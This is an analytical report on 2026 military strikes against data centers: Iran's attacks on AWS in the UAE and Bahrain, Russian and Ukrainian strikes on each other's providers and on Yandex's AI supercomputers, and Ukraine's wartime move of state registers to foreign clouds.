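AWS published its assessment on September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes. It could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still trying to recover data in the other two, including the one that had kept running in March, according to the copy of the notice in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

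Data losses were worse in Bahrain than in the UAE. AWS could not restore any data held only in the Bahrain region, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The damage covered several zones and, in AWS's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers in the UAE could still recover data they had copied from the lost zone to a working one, but customers in Bahrain who had also copied data between zones could lose everything.

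It is unclear which attack caused the loss in Bahrain. In early March, AWS reported damage to only one facility there. But MongoDB, which runs databases for its customers on AWS, was warning those customers well before September. After the April 30 update, its *Impaired Cluster Operations* said that databases in Bahrain were not running, customers could not move them, and nobody could recover data held only there. The July missiles may have destroyed equipment that AWS still hoped to salvage, but users had lost the use of the region months earlier.

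MongoDB's notice also shows why a backup in another country has to exist before an attack. Some customers could still copy data out of the damaged UAE region after the strikes, but by the time of the notice, customers could not copy data out of Bahrain.

AWS said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also quotes AWS as saying that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update on restoring service "in the coming months".

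Iran's strikes did not seriously hurt Amazon's business. Amazon waived all usage charges in the UAE region for March, which openclaweco, a minor technology site, estimated cost the company $150 million. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month, so the waiver would equal roughly 1% of a month's revenue. Equipment losses and later months without billing add to that total.

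### Did the sites serve American forces?

The IRGC says it attacked Amazon because the company supports American military and intelligence operations. Amazon does support such operations. It shares the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to RUSI, AWS also hosts the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir, and has long-term contracts with the Israeli armed forces.

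None of this shows that military software was running in the buildings Iran hit. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between countries. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these sites. The IRGC told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the facilities' role in supporting enemy operations, which suggests that it did not already know. The American military did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected its work, so Iran may still not know.

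Iran's choice of targets in July weakens the military explanation. AWS had been telling customers for almost three months that the Bahrain region could not run their applications, so there was probably little military computing left there to disrupt. The IRGC also said the July 21 attack was retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Whatever its computers were doing, the building was a convenient target for retaliation because it was American-owned, Iran had already hit it, and Bahrain hosts American forces.

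Economic pressure fits the pattern of strikes better than a military motive does. The Gulf states had spent years presenting themselves as a safe place for foreign money, and American technology companies were among the most valuable businesses they had attracted. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage that reputation, frighten investors and show ordinary people in the Gulf that the war could reach them. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* points out that data centers are expensive and economically important whether or not an army uses them. Iran may well also have hoped to disrupt American operations, but it had no good reason to expect that the strikes would do so.

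### Stargate UAE

In April, Iran threatened a much larger target, Stargate UAE, which is the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati AI company G42 with OpenAI and other American partners. Stargate UAE alone costs about $30 billion. Iran warned of the site's "total and complete destruction" and released a video with a map purportedly showing it, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. The campus is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war, so it would be at risk from stray weapons even if Iran had not threatened it.

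There is no public report of a strike on the campus itself, but the threat and the attacks on AWS seem to have changed the project. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials had planned a single 26-square-kilometer campus, but four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would continue where it is, with some added protection.

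The other measures under discussion included air defense, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials were considering building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to a final decision or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's specifics.

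Building a data center underground would protect its chips and stored data better than its ability to keep running, because the equipment that releases heat has to stay in contact with the outside air and power lines have to reach the site. An attacker might only be able to interrupt a buried data center instead of destroying it, which would be a large improvement for the owner.

Spreading data centers across more sites limits how much one attack can destroy. It suits inference better than training, which gets harder to coordinate as the distance between sites grows. The whole UAE is within Iran's range, so dispersal would also give the country more sites to defend.

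By autumn, the war had not obviously delayed the first phase of Stargate UAE. Khazna, the developer, said in September that it was on track to deliver 200 MW in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working capacity on November 18 but projected 200 MW for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. Its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so the projection is weak evidence about construction during the war.

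### Insurers and investors

Insurance has become more expensive and harder to find. Joe Macejak, of the insurance broker Marsh, told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects and some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks. CNN reports that even insured companies cannot pass all of the risk to an insurer. These problems matter more for an AI campus than for an ordinary office building because lenders usually want insurance on anything they finance, and a gigawatt campus needs tens of billions of dollars.

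Simpler forms of physical protection add less to construction costs. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, cite an estimate that features such as perimeter walls and server shielding raise these costs by about 5% to 7%. For Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, and it does not appear to cover air defense or tunnels.

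Investors have stayed in the Gulf. Fattah and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain was raising $2.5 billion for data centers and still planned more than six gigawatts of capacity. While its UAE and Bahrain cloud regions were still damaged, Amazon announced up to 50 MW of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. An adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were carrying on almost as before and others were waiting to see what happened.

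Western companies can hedge more easily than Gulf governments can. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University and an AI investor, expects the big cloud companies to spread their data centers more widely. He warns that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's largest projects could end up full of unused servers. OpenAI has already pulled back from other Stargate sites outside the United States, although it says it is making good progress in the UAE.

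### An unsafe region or a successful recovery?

Iran's strikes support the view that the Gulf is unsafe for AI compute. They hit data centers in two countries, struck repeatedly in Bahrain, and kept AWS from restoring normal service for more than six months. No company can move a finished campus out of range, and renewed fighting could bring more strikes. Helima Croft, of the bank RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that the attacks and threats undermine confidence in the region as a place for AI investment.

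Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not end those plans. Soliman accepts that Iran attacked the data centers to create hesitation about AI infrastructure in the UAE, but thinks it failed. The continued building and fundraising support that view. The redesign reported four months after Soliman wrote counts somewhat against it, because Iran appears to have forced one of the world's largest AI projects, which it had not hit, to reconsider where and how to build.

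Most customers resumed work despite the damage to the data centers, and the July missiles caused almost no interruptions. Cloud redundancy worked well for companies that had copies in another country, less well for those that relied on several zones in one region, and not at all for those whose only copy was in an affected facility. But it worked by moving customers' workloads out of the Gulf, so their recovery does not mean that data centers in the region are safe.

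Moving workloads to other regions would be harder for an AI campus. AWS's other regions had room for the Gulf's banking apps and company databases. Once complete, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would have about two million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce compute and inference capacity already are. If Iran disabled a campus of that size, OpenAI would struggle to find enough idle chips to replace those it lost.

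## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers, 2026

In mid-September 2026, six months after Iran first hit AWS, Russia stepped up its attacks on data centers and internet providers in Ukraine. Ukraine answered on October 8 with drone strikes on Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Russia attacked many operators in Kyiv, some of them inside office buildings, while Ukraine attacked a few large sites, including those where Yandex trains its AI models.

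### The strikes on Kyiv

Between September 23 and 25, Russian strikes damaged sites used by at least seven companies, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine data centers and telecom infrastructure* (2026). On the first day, around 100,000 households in the Kyiv area had trouble getting online. The internet provider Crazy Network lost the use of a major traffic exchange, which disrupted service as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region, in western Ukraine. The next night's attacks destroyed a data center that housed the servers of MiroHost, a web hosting company. On September 25, Russia hit the telecoms company Datagroup and the data center operator Cosmonova.

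The September 25 drone strike on the business center that housed Datagroup's site killed four people and injured seven, including a child. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that three of the dead were in a parking lot outside. Datagroup said none of its employees were hurt, so the strike seems to have harmed others in and around the building more than the data center's staff.

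Other casualties that week are harder to connect with data centers. On September 28, a strike set fire to a National Academy of Sciences building in Kyiv, killing one person and injuring three. The telecoms company Ukrtelecom has an office nearby, but it is unclear whether Russia was targeting that office. A drone also caused casualties in an office building in Dnipro, and the regional government did not say which companies worked there.

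Datagroup's customers barely noticed the September strike. The company ran its services from backup sites, kept all customer data and began repairs. Cosmonova kept its customers' data because it had copies elsewhere, but it had to shut down its data center. The shutdown interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), which dates the attack to September 26.

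On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at one of Datagroup's data centers, and the company said it could never reopen the site (NV's *Russian missile strike permanently shuts down Datagroup data center* (2026)). It is not clear whether this was the same building that the drone had damaged. The missile carried a much larger warhead than the drone, which helps explain why Datagroup could plan repairs in September but not in October. The company again moved its services to backup sites and kept serving its customers, but the loss left it with less backup capacity for any later attack.

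Russian strikes forced several other operators out of their data centers. Omega Telecom announced on October 6 that its Kyiv data center was closing, and it began restoring customers' connections from backup sites. NV's *Russian raids shut Kyiv Omega Telecom data site* (2026) also reports that the Parkovyi data center closed permanently after repeated strikes, and that another attack demolished Dline.ua's data center, with the company's technicians moving every client to backup servers.

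Russia destroyed a good deal of equipment without cutting Ukraine off from the internet. The country has thousands of internet providers, and no single building matters much to the whole network. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, considers a nationwide shutdown unlikely. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, expects customers to pay more as providers repair and replace damaged equipment. Some companies have moved data out of Ukraine, as the government had already done with much of its own.

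### Russia's military justification

On September 26, Russia's Defense Ministry justified the strikes by saying that the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's army, according to Meduza. The ministry may be right about some of them, since armies use commercial networks, but it offered little evidence that outsiders could check.

Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. The buildings may still have held military data, because backup sites could have taken over military traffic as they did civilian traffic, and Ukraine would have good reason not to disclose a successful hit. The strikes had clear civilian effects but no visible military ones.

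The ministry also weakened its own case a day after giving its military reason, when it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" with the comment "Mandatory!" The joke only makes sense if the aim is to take the internet away from ordinary people.

Ukrainians offered other explanations. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Russia wanted to cut off the networks that carry air raid alerts to mobile phones, which would make every other attack on the city deadlier. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, thought the aim was to disrupt businesses and spread panic. ISW similarly argues that Russia's ground offensives failed in 2026 and that the Kremlin is looking for other ways to win, including attacks on the economy. Russia had also intensified its strikes on ports, railways and warehouses, so ISW's explanation fits the wider campaign better than a search for military servers does.

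### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Ukraine hit at least six Russian data centers in October.

| Date | Place | Operator or main user | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Site stopped completely |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Part of the site stopped |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Site stopped completely |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | Damage to a site under construction |
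| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Little public information |
| Reported October 25 | Gorodets | Finance Ministry | Damage; effect on records unclear |

Kyiv called the Yandex strikes retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). The strikes also continued Ukraine's existing campaign against the Russian economy, which had been hitting oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses.

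The Kaluga site is Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 MW, according to Fire Point, the Ukrainian company whose drones struck it. That is small compared with American AI campuses such as Abilene, which has about 19 times as much power. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports Fire Point's claim that the drones disabled several of the site's modules.

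Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that its services were running normally after the strike at Balakovo. Some Russian commentators concluded that state-controlled Sberbank protects its data centers better than Yandex does (KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story). The comparison is unfair to Yandex because it lost three working data centers, while Sberbank was still building the one that Ukraine hit. The drones that attacked Balakovo that night also killed one person and damaged several apartment buildings, according to the regional governor (The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026)).

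The Gorodets data center is over 600 miles from the front line and reportedly holds several state registries, including the tax service's database. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* reports that Gorodets is one of two centers in different places that share the tax service's work. If so, the Kremlin is unlikely to have lost its taxpayer records, a possibility the article raises.

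### Yandex's outages and recovery

Yandex's outages were far wider than anything Russia had caused in Ukraine. Its email, payments, file storage and taxi apps had problems, as did other companies that rented its servers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists a fast-food chain, news sites, St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. Arbitration courts in Russia reportedly canceled or postponed hearings.

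Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centers, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, but Ukraine hit three within four days. In a simplified example, six equal data centers each run at five-sixths of their capacity, so any five can carry the full load, but three can carry only 60% of it. The real figure was different because Yandex's sites differ in size and Kaluga kept some of its capacity, but no company that plans for one failure can expect to get through three without outages.

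Russia requires companies to keep data in the country, which makes them more vulnerable because Ukrainian drones can reach a growing share of that data. AWS customers in the Gulf, by contrast, could move their data to other countries, and many did.

Yandex restored its key services by the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike, according to Karpenko's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на "Диске"* (2026). Recovering stored files took longer. Users of Yandex Disk, a personal file storage service, could access 96% of their data by October 28, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026), and 99.55% by November 19. On December 2, Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, reported that 99.99% of files were accessible.

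Yandex Cloud, which rents servers and storage to businesses, restored 97.16% of its customers' data but permanently lost the other 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that this could amount to 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed severe damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform, and said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. It now turns backups on by default and is spreading its cloud computing across new, independent sites in Russia's regions (ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026)).

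Repairing the buildings will take longer than restoring the services did. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Yandex has not published a total cost, but it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, so the strikes probably hurt its business more than Iran's strikes hurt Amazon's.

Ukraine also claimed a benefit outside Russia. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49% of its usual level after the strikes, and Zelensky said that social media had less hatred and provocation because there were fewer bots. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that others soon disputed this. Even if the measurement is right, the drop may have little to do with propaganda, because "bot traffic" can include harmless programs such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines, and Yandex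 runs Russia's biggest search engine.

### The supercomputers and Russian AI

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Ukraine's strikes therefore put all three out of service within four days.

Early reports suggested that Yandex might have permanently lost servers in the Ukrainian strikes on its data centers. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), republished from the science news outlet T-invariant, four computing specialists said that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage. Yandex cools many of its servers with filtered outside air, which can carry soot onto electronics far from the flames. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board, and other combustion products corrode its connections. The specialists thought that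 cleaning the machines could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

On October 26, Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged. It had already moved all three and was setting them up at new sites, where they would resume running its services and training language models (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers and investors, so its statement is not conclusive. But its account is more likely to be right, at least in outline, because it could inspect the machines, while the specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling system and the usual effects of fires. Some hidden soot damage could still appear once the computers are running again.

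If Yandex is right, Ukraine interrupted Yandex's AI training for weeks or perhaps a few months, much less than the years forecast early on. The company could move its three computers partly because they work independently, so they did not all have to fit in one new building. Moving the chips of an AI campus like Abilene would be much harder, since few places have a gigawatt of spare power.

The most pessimistic assessments of Russian AI came before Yandex's statement. Mikhail Klimarev, who leads an internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race. Martin's forecast of a setback, published on October 16, was based on the difficulty of replacing Yandex's Nvidia A100 chips. Both conclusions were reasonable while the supercomputers' condition was unknown, but they depend on damage that Yandex now denies.

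Sanctions were slowing Russia's AI development long before the drone strikes. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and has since released several better generations. The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to 101st because others built faster ones. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that difficulty buying modern GPUs was the main reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China. Sberbank puts the gap at up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by Martin puts it at three to five years. Sberbank has an interest in giving a low estimate because it builds one of Russia's two main AI models.

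Sanctions would also prolong any real loss of chips. Klimarev told Reuters that Russian buyers have to import chips through indirect routes, at high prices, from sellers willing to risk punishment. Sberbank is discussing purchases from Chinese manufacturers, but its deputy head Alexander Vedyakhin said that Nvidia's dominance in AI software is an even greater problem than the chips. A developer that switches to another brand has to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips.

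The strike on Balakovo may matter more for Russian AI in the long run. Russian state media reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, which is due to start operating in 2027. If the chips had not yet arrived, Sberbank lost construction time, which is easier to make up than lost hardware. But it must now decide whether to install scarce chips in a building that Ukraine has shown it can hit.

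The strikes affected users of Russian AI sooner than they affected its developers. Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa, and several AI chatbots had lasting disruptions. Moving these services to other data centers requires spare chips, and Russia has few.

### Did retaliation stop the strikes?

Russia kept attacking data centers after Ukraine struck back. On October 11, three days after Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, Russia's Defense Ministry announced new strikes on data centers (Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026)). Eight days later, a Russian missile destroyed Datagroup's data center. By then, Ukraine had hit three Yandex sites, as well as Sberbank's and VKontakte's.

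Russia may have attacked Ukrainian data centers less often in October than in September. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by the Russian state news agency, lists strikes on five data centers on six occasions in October, in the southern cities of Odesa and Mykolaiv and around Kyiv. In September, Russia had damaged sites used by seven companies in three days. But the September figure comes from Ukrainian reports and the October figure from Russian ones, and Sputnik's list does not mention Dline.ua. If the attacks did decline, one possible reason is that several of Kyiv's data centers had closed for good by October and their customers had moved, so Russia had less to gain from attacking what remained.

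Ukraine's civilian services fared better than Russia's in the exchange. Ukraine's network kept working under repeated attack, while three nights of Ukrainian strikes disrupted daily life across Russia and in six other countries. If that did not persuade Russia to stop, a milder response is unlikely to have done so. The two countries were already attacking each other's refineries, power stations and ports, and Russia had little reason to think that Ukraine would reduce those attacks if Russia spared its data centers. The exchange is therefore a poor test of MAIM, which concerns states that are still at peace and have much more to lose by starting such an exchange.

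A deal to protect data centers looked unlikely by December. Vedomosti reported on December 2 that Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova had ruled out any truce with Ukraine. Both governments have been preparing for more attacks. Zelensky approved extra protection for data centers on September 25 and made senior officials personally responsible for it. In mid-October, Russia's digital development ministry said it was talking with the military about defending data centers.

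## Ukraine's transfer of government data to foreign clouds

Many of the Ukrainian government's records were already abroad when Russian strikes closed data centers in Kyiv in the autumn of 2026. The government began moving them in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, with help from American cloud companies. Most of the detailed accounts of the move come from those companies and the ministry that ran it, all of which had reasons to present it as a success.

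### The change in the law

Before the war, the government ran its systems on servers in its own buildings. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) attributes this to a longstanding law that barred public authorities from using the public cloud (computing that a company rents out to many customers). A wider ban took effect on December 15, 2021, prohibiting anyone from processing legally protected personal data in clouds or data centers outside Ukraine. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) thought legislators had probably meant the ban to cover only official registers. On December 16, parliament voted to repeal it, but a month later the speaker had still not signed the repeal.

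On February 17, 2022, a week before the invasion, 232 members of parliament voted for a Law on Cloud Services that had been pending since 2019, according to the European Business Association's *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services* (2022). Amazon and Microsoft both say this vote let the government send its data abroad, as does Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

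The Law on Cloud Services lifted the December ban on personal data, but it still forbade state bodies to process the government's most important data, official registers and state secrets, in data centers abroad. A later ministry analysis confirms that the law took effect only in September 2022.

On March 12, the cabinet allowed state and local authorities to put their systems in foreign clouds, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. On March 15, parliament passed a law that allowed public registers and their backups to be kept abroad during martial law and for six months afterwards. The law also let officials store encrypted copies in Ukrainian embassies. A separate decree had given banks permission on March 8, according to Cloudfresh's *The use of cloud technology under martial law in the financial sector*.

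Ukraine therefore did not clearly have the right to move its registers abroad until more than two weeks into the war. Victor Zhora, then a senior official at the state cybersecurity agency, told AFCEA's *Ukraine* that his colleagues had drafted the first version of the rule in three or four hours on February 23, the day before the invasion.

### The transfer

On February 24, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials at the embassy in London and went through a list of applications. Amazon then sent three Snowballs, which are rugged portable devices for storing and processing data, from Dublin to Poland, The Stack reports. They reached Kraków on Saturday morning and Ukraine that night, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022). Officials copied data from government servers onto the devices and transferred it from there to Amazon's data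 centers. Portable storage helps when network links are slow or unreliable. Sending 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes at least nine days.

Amazon says that by the war's fourth month it had taken in more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. The total is only a rough guide, since an earlier Amazon count, in Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*, gives the same 10 petabytes for 27 ministries and 18 universities. The Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* still reported 10 petabytes in December 2022.

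PrivatBank, which serves about 40% of Ukrainians, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data off 3,500 servers in under 45 days. That is an average of about 8 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of a single modern fiber link.

Microsoft worked with more than 90 digital officers across the government. Within ten weeks they had moved many of the central government's most important systems, and the company's free services had reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Some of these bodies may also appear in Amazon's count, so adding the two sets of figures could count them twice. The government also used other hosts. Data Center Dynamics' *Amid Russian invasion, Ukrainian government moves data to Poland* mentions a private cloud in Poland and talks with Estonia and France.

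Ukraine could now move government registers abroad, including those of land, property rights, companies, the population and officials' declared assets. By June 2022, about 150 registers or backups had moved abroad or were under discussion, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*. Property records were especially valuable because an occupier could exploit their loss to give homes and land to its supporters. Russian forces seized local data centers in Kherson, according to *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a study from NATO CCDCOE, the alliance's cyber defense center in Tallinn.

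### The missile strike, and what the transfer saved

Zhora says a cruise missile hit a data center on March 1, 2022. Microsoft also reports an early missile attack on a government data center. Deputy minister George Dubinskiy said the data there was already in a cloud in another country.

These accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same strike. On March 1 the cabinet had not yet allowed foreign hosting, and Zhora told AFCEA that using the cloud was illegal at the time. SABC News reported that in March he was still calling a move abroad "Plan B or C", subject to parliament's approval. Either some data left before the rules allowed it or Dubinskiy meant a later strike. Copies inside Ukraine may also have helped preserve the data. Two weeks before the invasion, officials had started moving servers to safer parts of the country, and they later put some in containers on trucks.

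The evidence that services kept running is better. Refugees in Poland could prove their identity with a phone because the registers behind Ukraine's digital ID cards stayed online, and people who had fled without papers could restore their documents. PrivatBank's customers could still reach their money. Microsoft also describes a state-owned grid operator that had already moved to Microsoft's cloud when Russia bombed the operator's data center. But Zhora says engineers could not separate some government systems from the machines they ran on. Officials switched these systems off, and many stayed offline for months.

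Amazon and Microsoft sell the cloud services that their accounts praise. Microsoft also argues in its report that national data centers, which compete with its own, suit peacetime better than war. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports that Fedorov said "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud" at an Amazon conference in Las Vegas. Iranian drones have since hit Amazon's cloud facilities. Ukraine's data was safe mostly because it was stored in countries that Russia was unwilling to bomb. NATO CCDCOE, which does not sell cloud services, still considers the outside help vital to Ukraine's survival online.

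### Estonia's data embassy

Ukraine improvised its arrangements during an invasion, whereas Estonia made its own in peacetime, after cyberattacks in 2007 exposed how much the state depended on its computers. In June 2017 Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to set up a data embassy, a data center on foreign soil controlled by the state that owns the data. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* lists the land, population and business registers and the state gazette among the embassy's contents. Some datasets are live copies and others are periodic backups, and the site can also run critical services, according to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* and a fact sheet from the same government-backed program.

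The site is not an embassy in the diplomatic sense, so the two countries could not rely on the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies. They wrote a separate agreement that gives immunity to a dedicated space in a data center that Luxembourg provides. Under Monaco's later agreement with Luxembourg, such immunity means that Luxembourg cannot search or requisition the premises, and its police and officials cannot enter without Monaco's consent except in an emergency such as a fire, according to DLA Piper (2022).

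Few countries have followed. Monaco signed an agreement for a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, partly because its territory of about two square kilometers is too small to hold a distant backup, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* adds that Singapore has looked at a site in India and that Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 to attract foreign data. India and the UAE agreed in January 2026 to explore setting up such embassies, according to the Times of Oman's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'*, but India has no working data embassy.

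Bahrain passed a law in 2018 offering itself as a neutral host for foreign data. Eight years later, Amazon could not restore any data held only in its Bahrain region. A data embassy's immunity binds the host government but doesn't protect the data from a third country's missiles. The host must therefore be both friendly and out of the war, and the Gulf states could not guarantee that they would stay out.

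### What dependence costs

NATO CCDCOE surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organizations between August and October 2025. More than 85% of the organizations relied heavily on American technology companies, though the sample is small and the survey covers security tools as well as clouds. The respondents' most common worry was that engineers had designed systems around one supplier's products in an emergency. Several experts said that switching would now mean rebuilding everything.

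A foreign supplier can also refuse service or change its terms. The study's example is Starlink, the satellite internet service controlled by Elon Musk. Musk declined to activate coverage for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet, and in October 2022 he said his company would stop providing the service free of charge. Data held by Amazon, Microsoft or Google can be just as exposed to US government decisions, because American law binds these companies wherever their servers are.

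Microsoft had committed $107 million in free technology services to the move by June 2022, and Amazon later put its total support for Ukraine at more than $75 million. Several organizations told NATO CCDCOE that they did not know whether such support would continue after the fighting, and the state may struggle to pay full commercial prices. Ukrainian cloud companies, which want this business for themselves, estimate that public and private customers already spend over $100 million a year on foreign cloud infrastructure, according to dev.ua.

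Government offices also cannot use data stored abroad if they lose their connection to it. The 2026 strikes on Kyiv's internet providers did not damage the foreign copies, but they could have cut people off from them. Users need electricity and a working internet connection to reach a live copy, and it can still be hacked. An encrypted backup in an embassy safe avoids most of that risk but cannot run a service.

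Countries that host Ukraine's data also take on risk. In 2022 Ukraine was negotiating over whether host governments would help defend its data against a cyberattack. A backup of the land register gives Russia little reason to attack Poland, but software that Ukraine's army uses in combat would give it a stronger reason, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one a data center holds. Iran struck data centers in Gulf states partly because those states were helping its enemy.

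Most of the Ukrainians surveyed accepted these drawbacks because they thought Russian attacks threatened their data more than foreign law did. That judgment seems right for a country under bombardment, but the argument is weaker for a country that still has time to negotiate terms.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The March 2022 law required state bodies to bring systems and registers hosted abroad back to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. In February 2025 the government adopted a resolution that lets them stay abroad. Fedorov said more than 100 registers and other systems were in the cloud by then.

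Ukraine has been slow to adopt permanent rules for public bodies' use of cloud services. In December 2025 the cabinet extended the transitional period for such use to the end of 2026 (American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine, *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*). In June 2026 it approved a bill to amend the Law on Cloud Services (sud.ua, *The Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft law*, 2026).

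The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's draft plan for 2026 to 2031, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, would combine three kinds of hosting. The most sensitive systems would run in underground or hardened data centers inside Ukraine, with backups in data embassies. Ordinary services would use commercial clouds from several suppliers, so that the state would not depend on any single company. The plan would bring some of Ukraine's computing back within range of Russian attack and rely on the protected sites and backups to keep it safe.

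The plan also shows that the move is still incomplete. In a December 2025 survey of public bodies that use cloud services, only 39% used them for backups and archives, and 35% for registers and databases. The main obstacles were a lack of money and skilled staff. Still, Russia's attacks on Kyiv's data centers in September 2026 did no known damage to government networks. That is consistent with the foreign copies having worked as intended, although Russia mostly hit commercial operators.

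### Records can leave, but a campus cannot

An AI developer could use Ukraine's method for its models, and it would be much easier. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and a full checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes. The table shows how long each would take to transfer at the pace of PrivatBank's move.

| Data | Size | Time at PrivatBank's pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
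| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | about half an hour |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 terabytes | under 4 hours |
| PrivatBank's client data | 4 petabytes | 45 days |
| Amazon's total for Ukraine | 10 petabytes | about 16 weeks |

Each extra copy of a model's weights gives spies another chance to steal them, and theft is a bigger concern for a leading AI developer than for a land registry. Apart from that risk, copying data to foreign clouds works at least as well for weights as for tax records.

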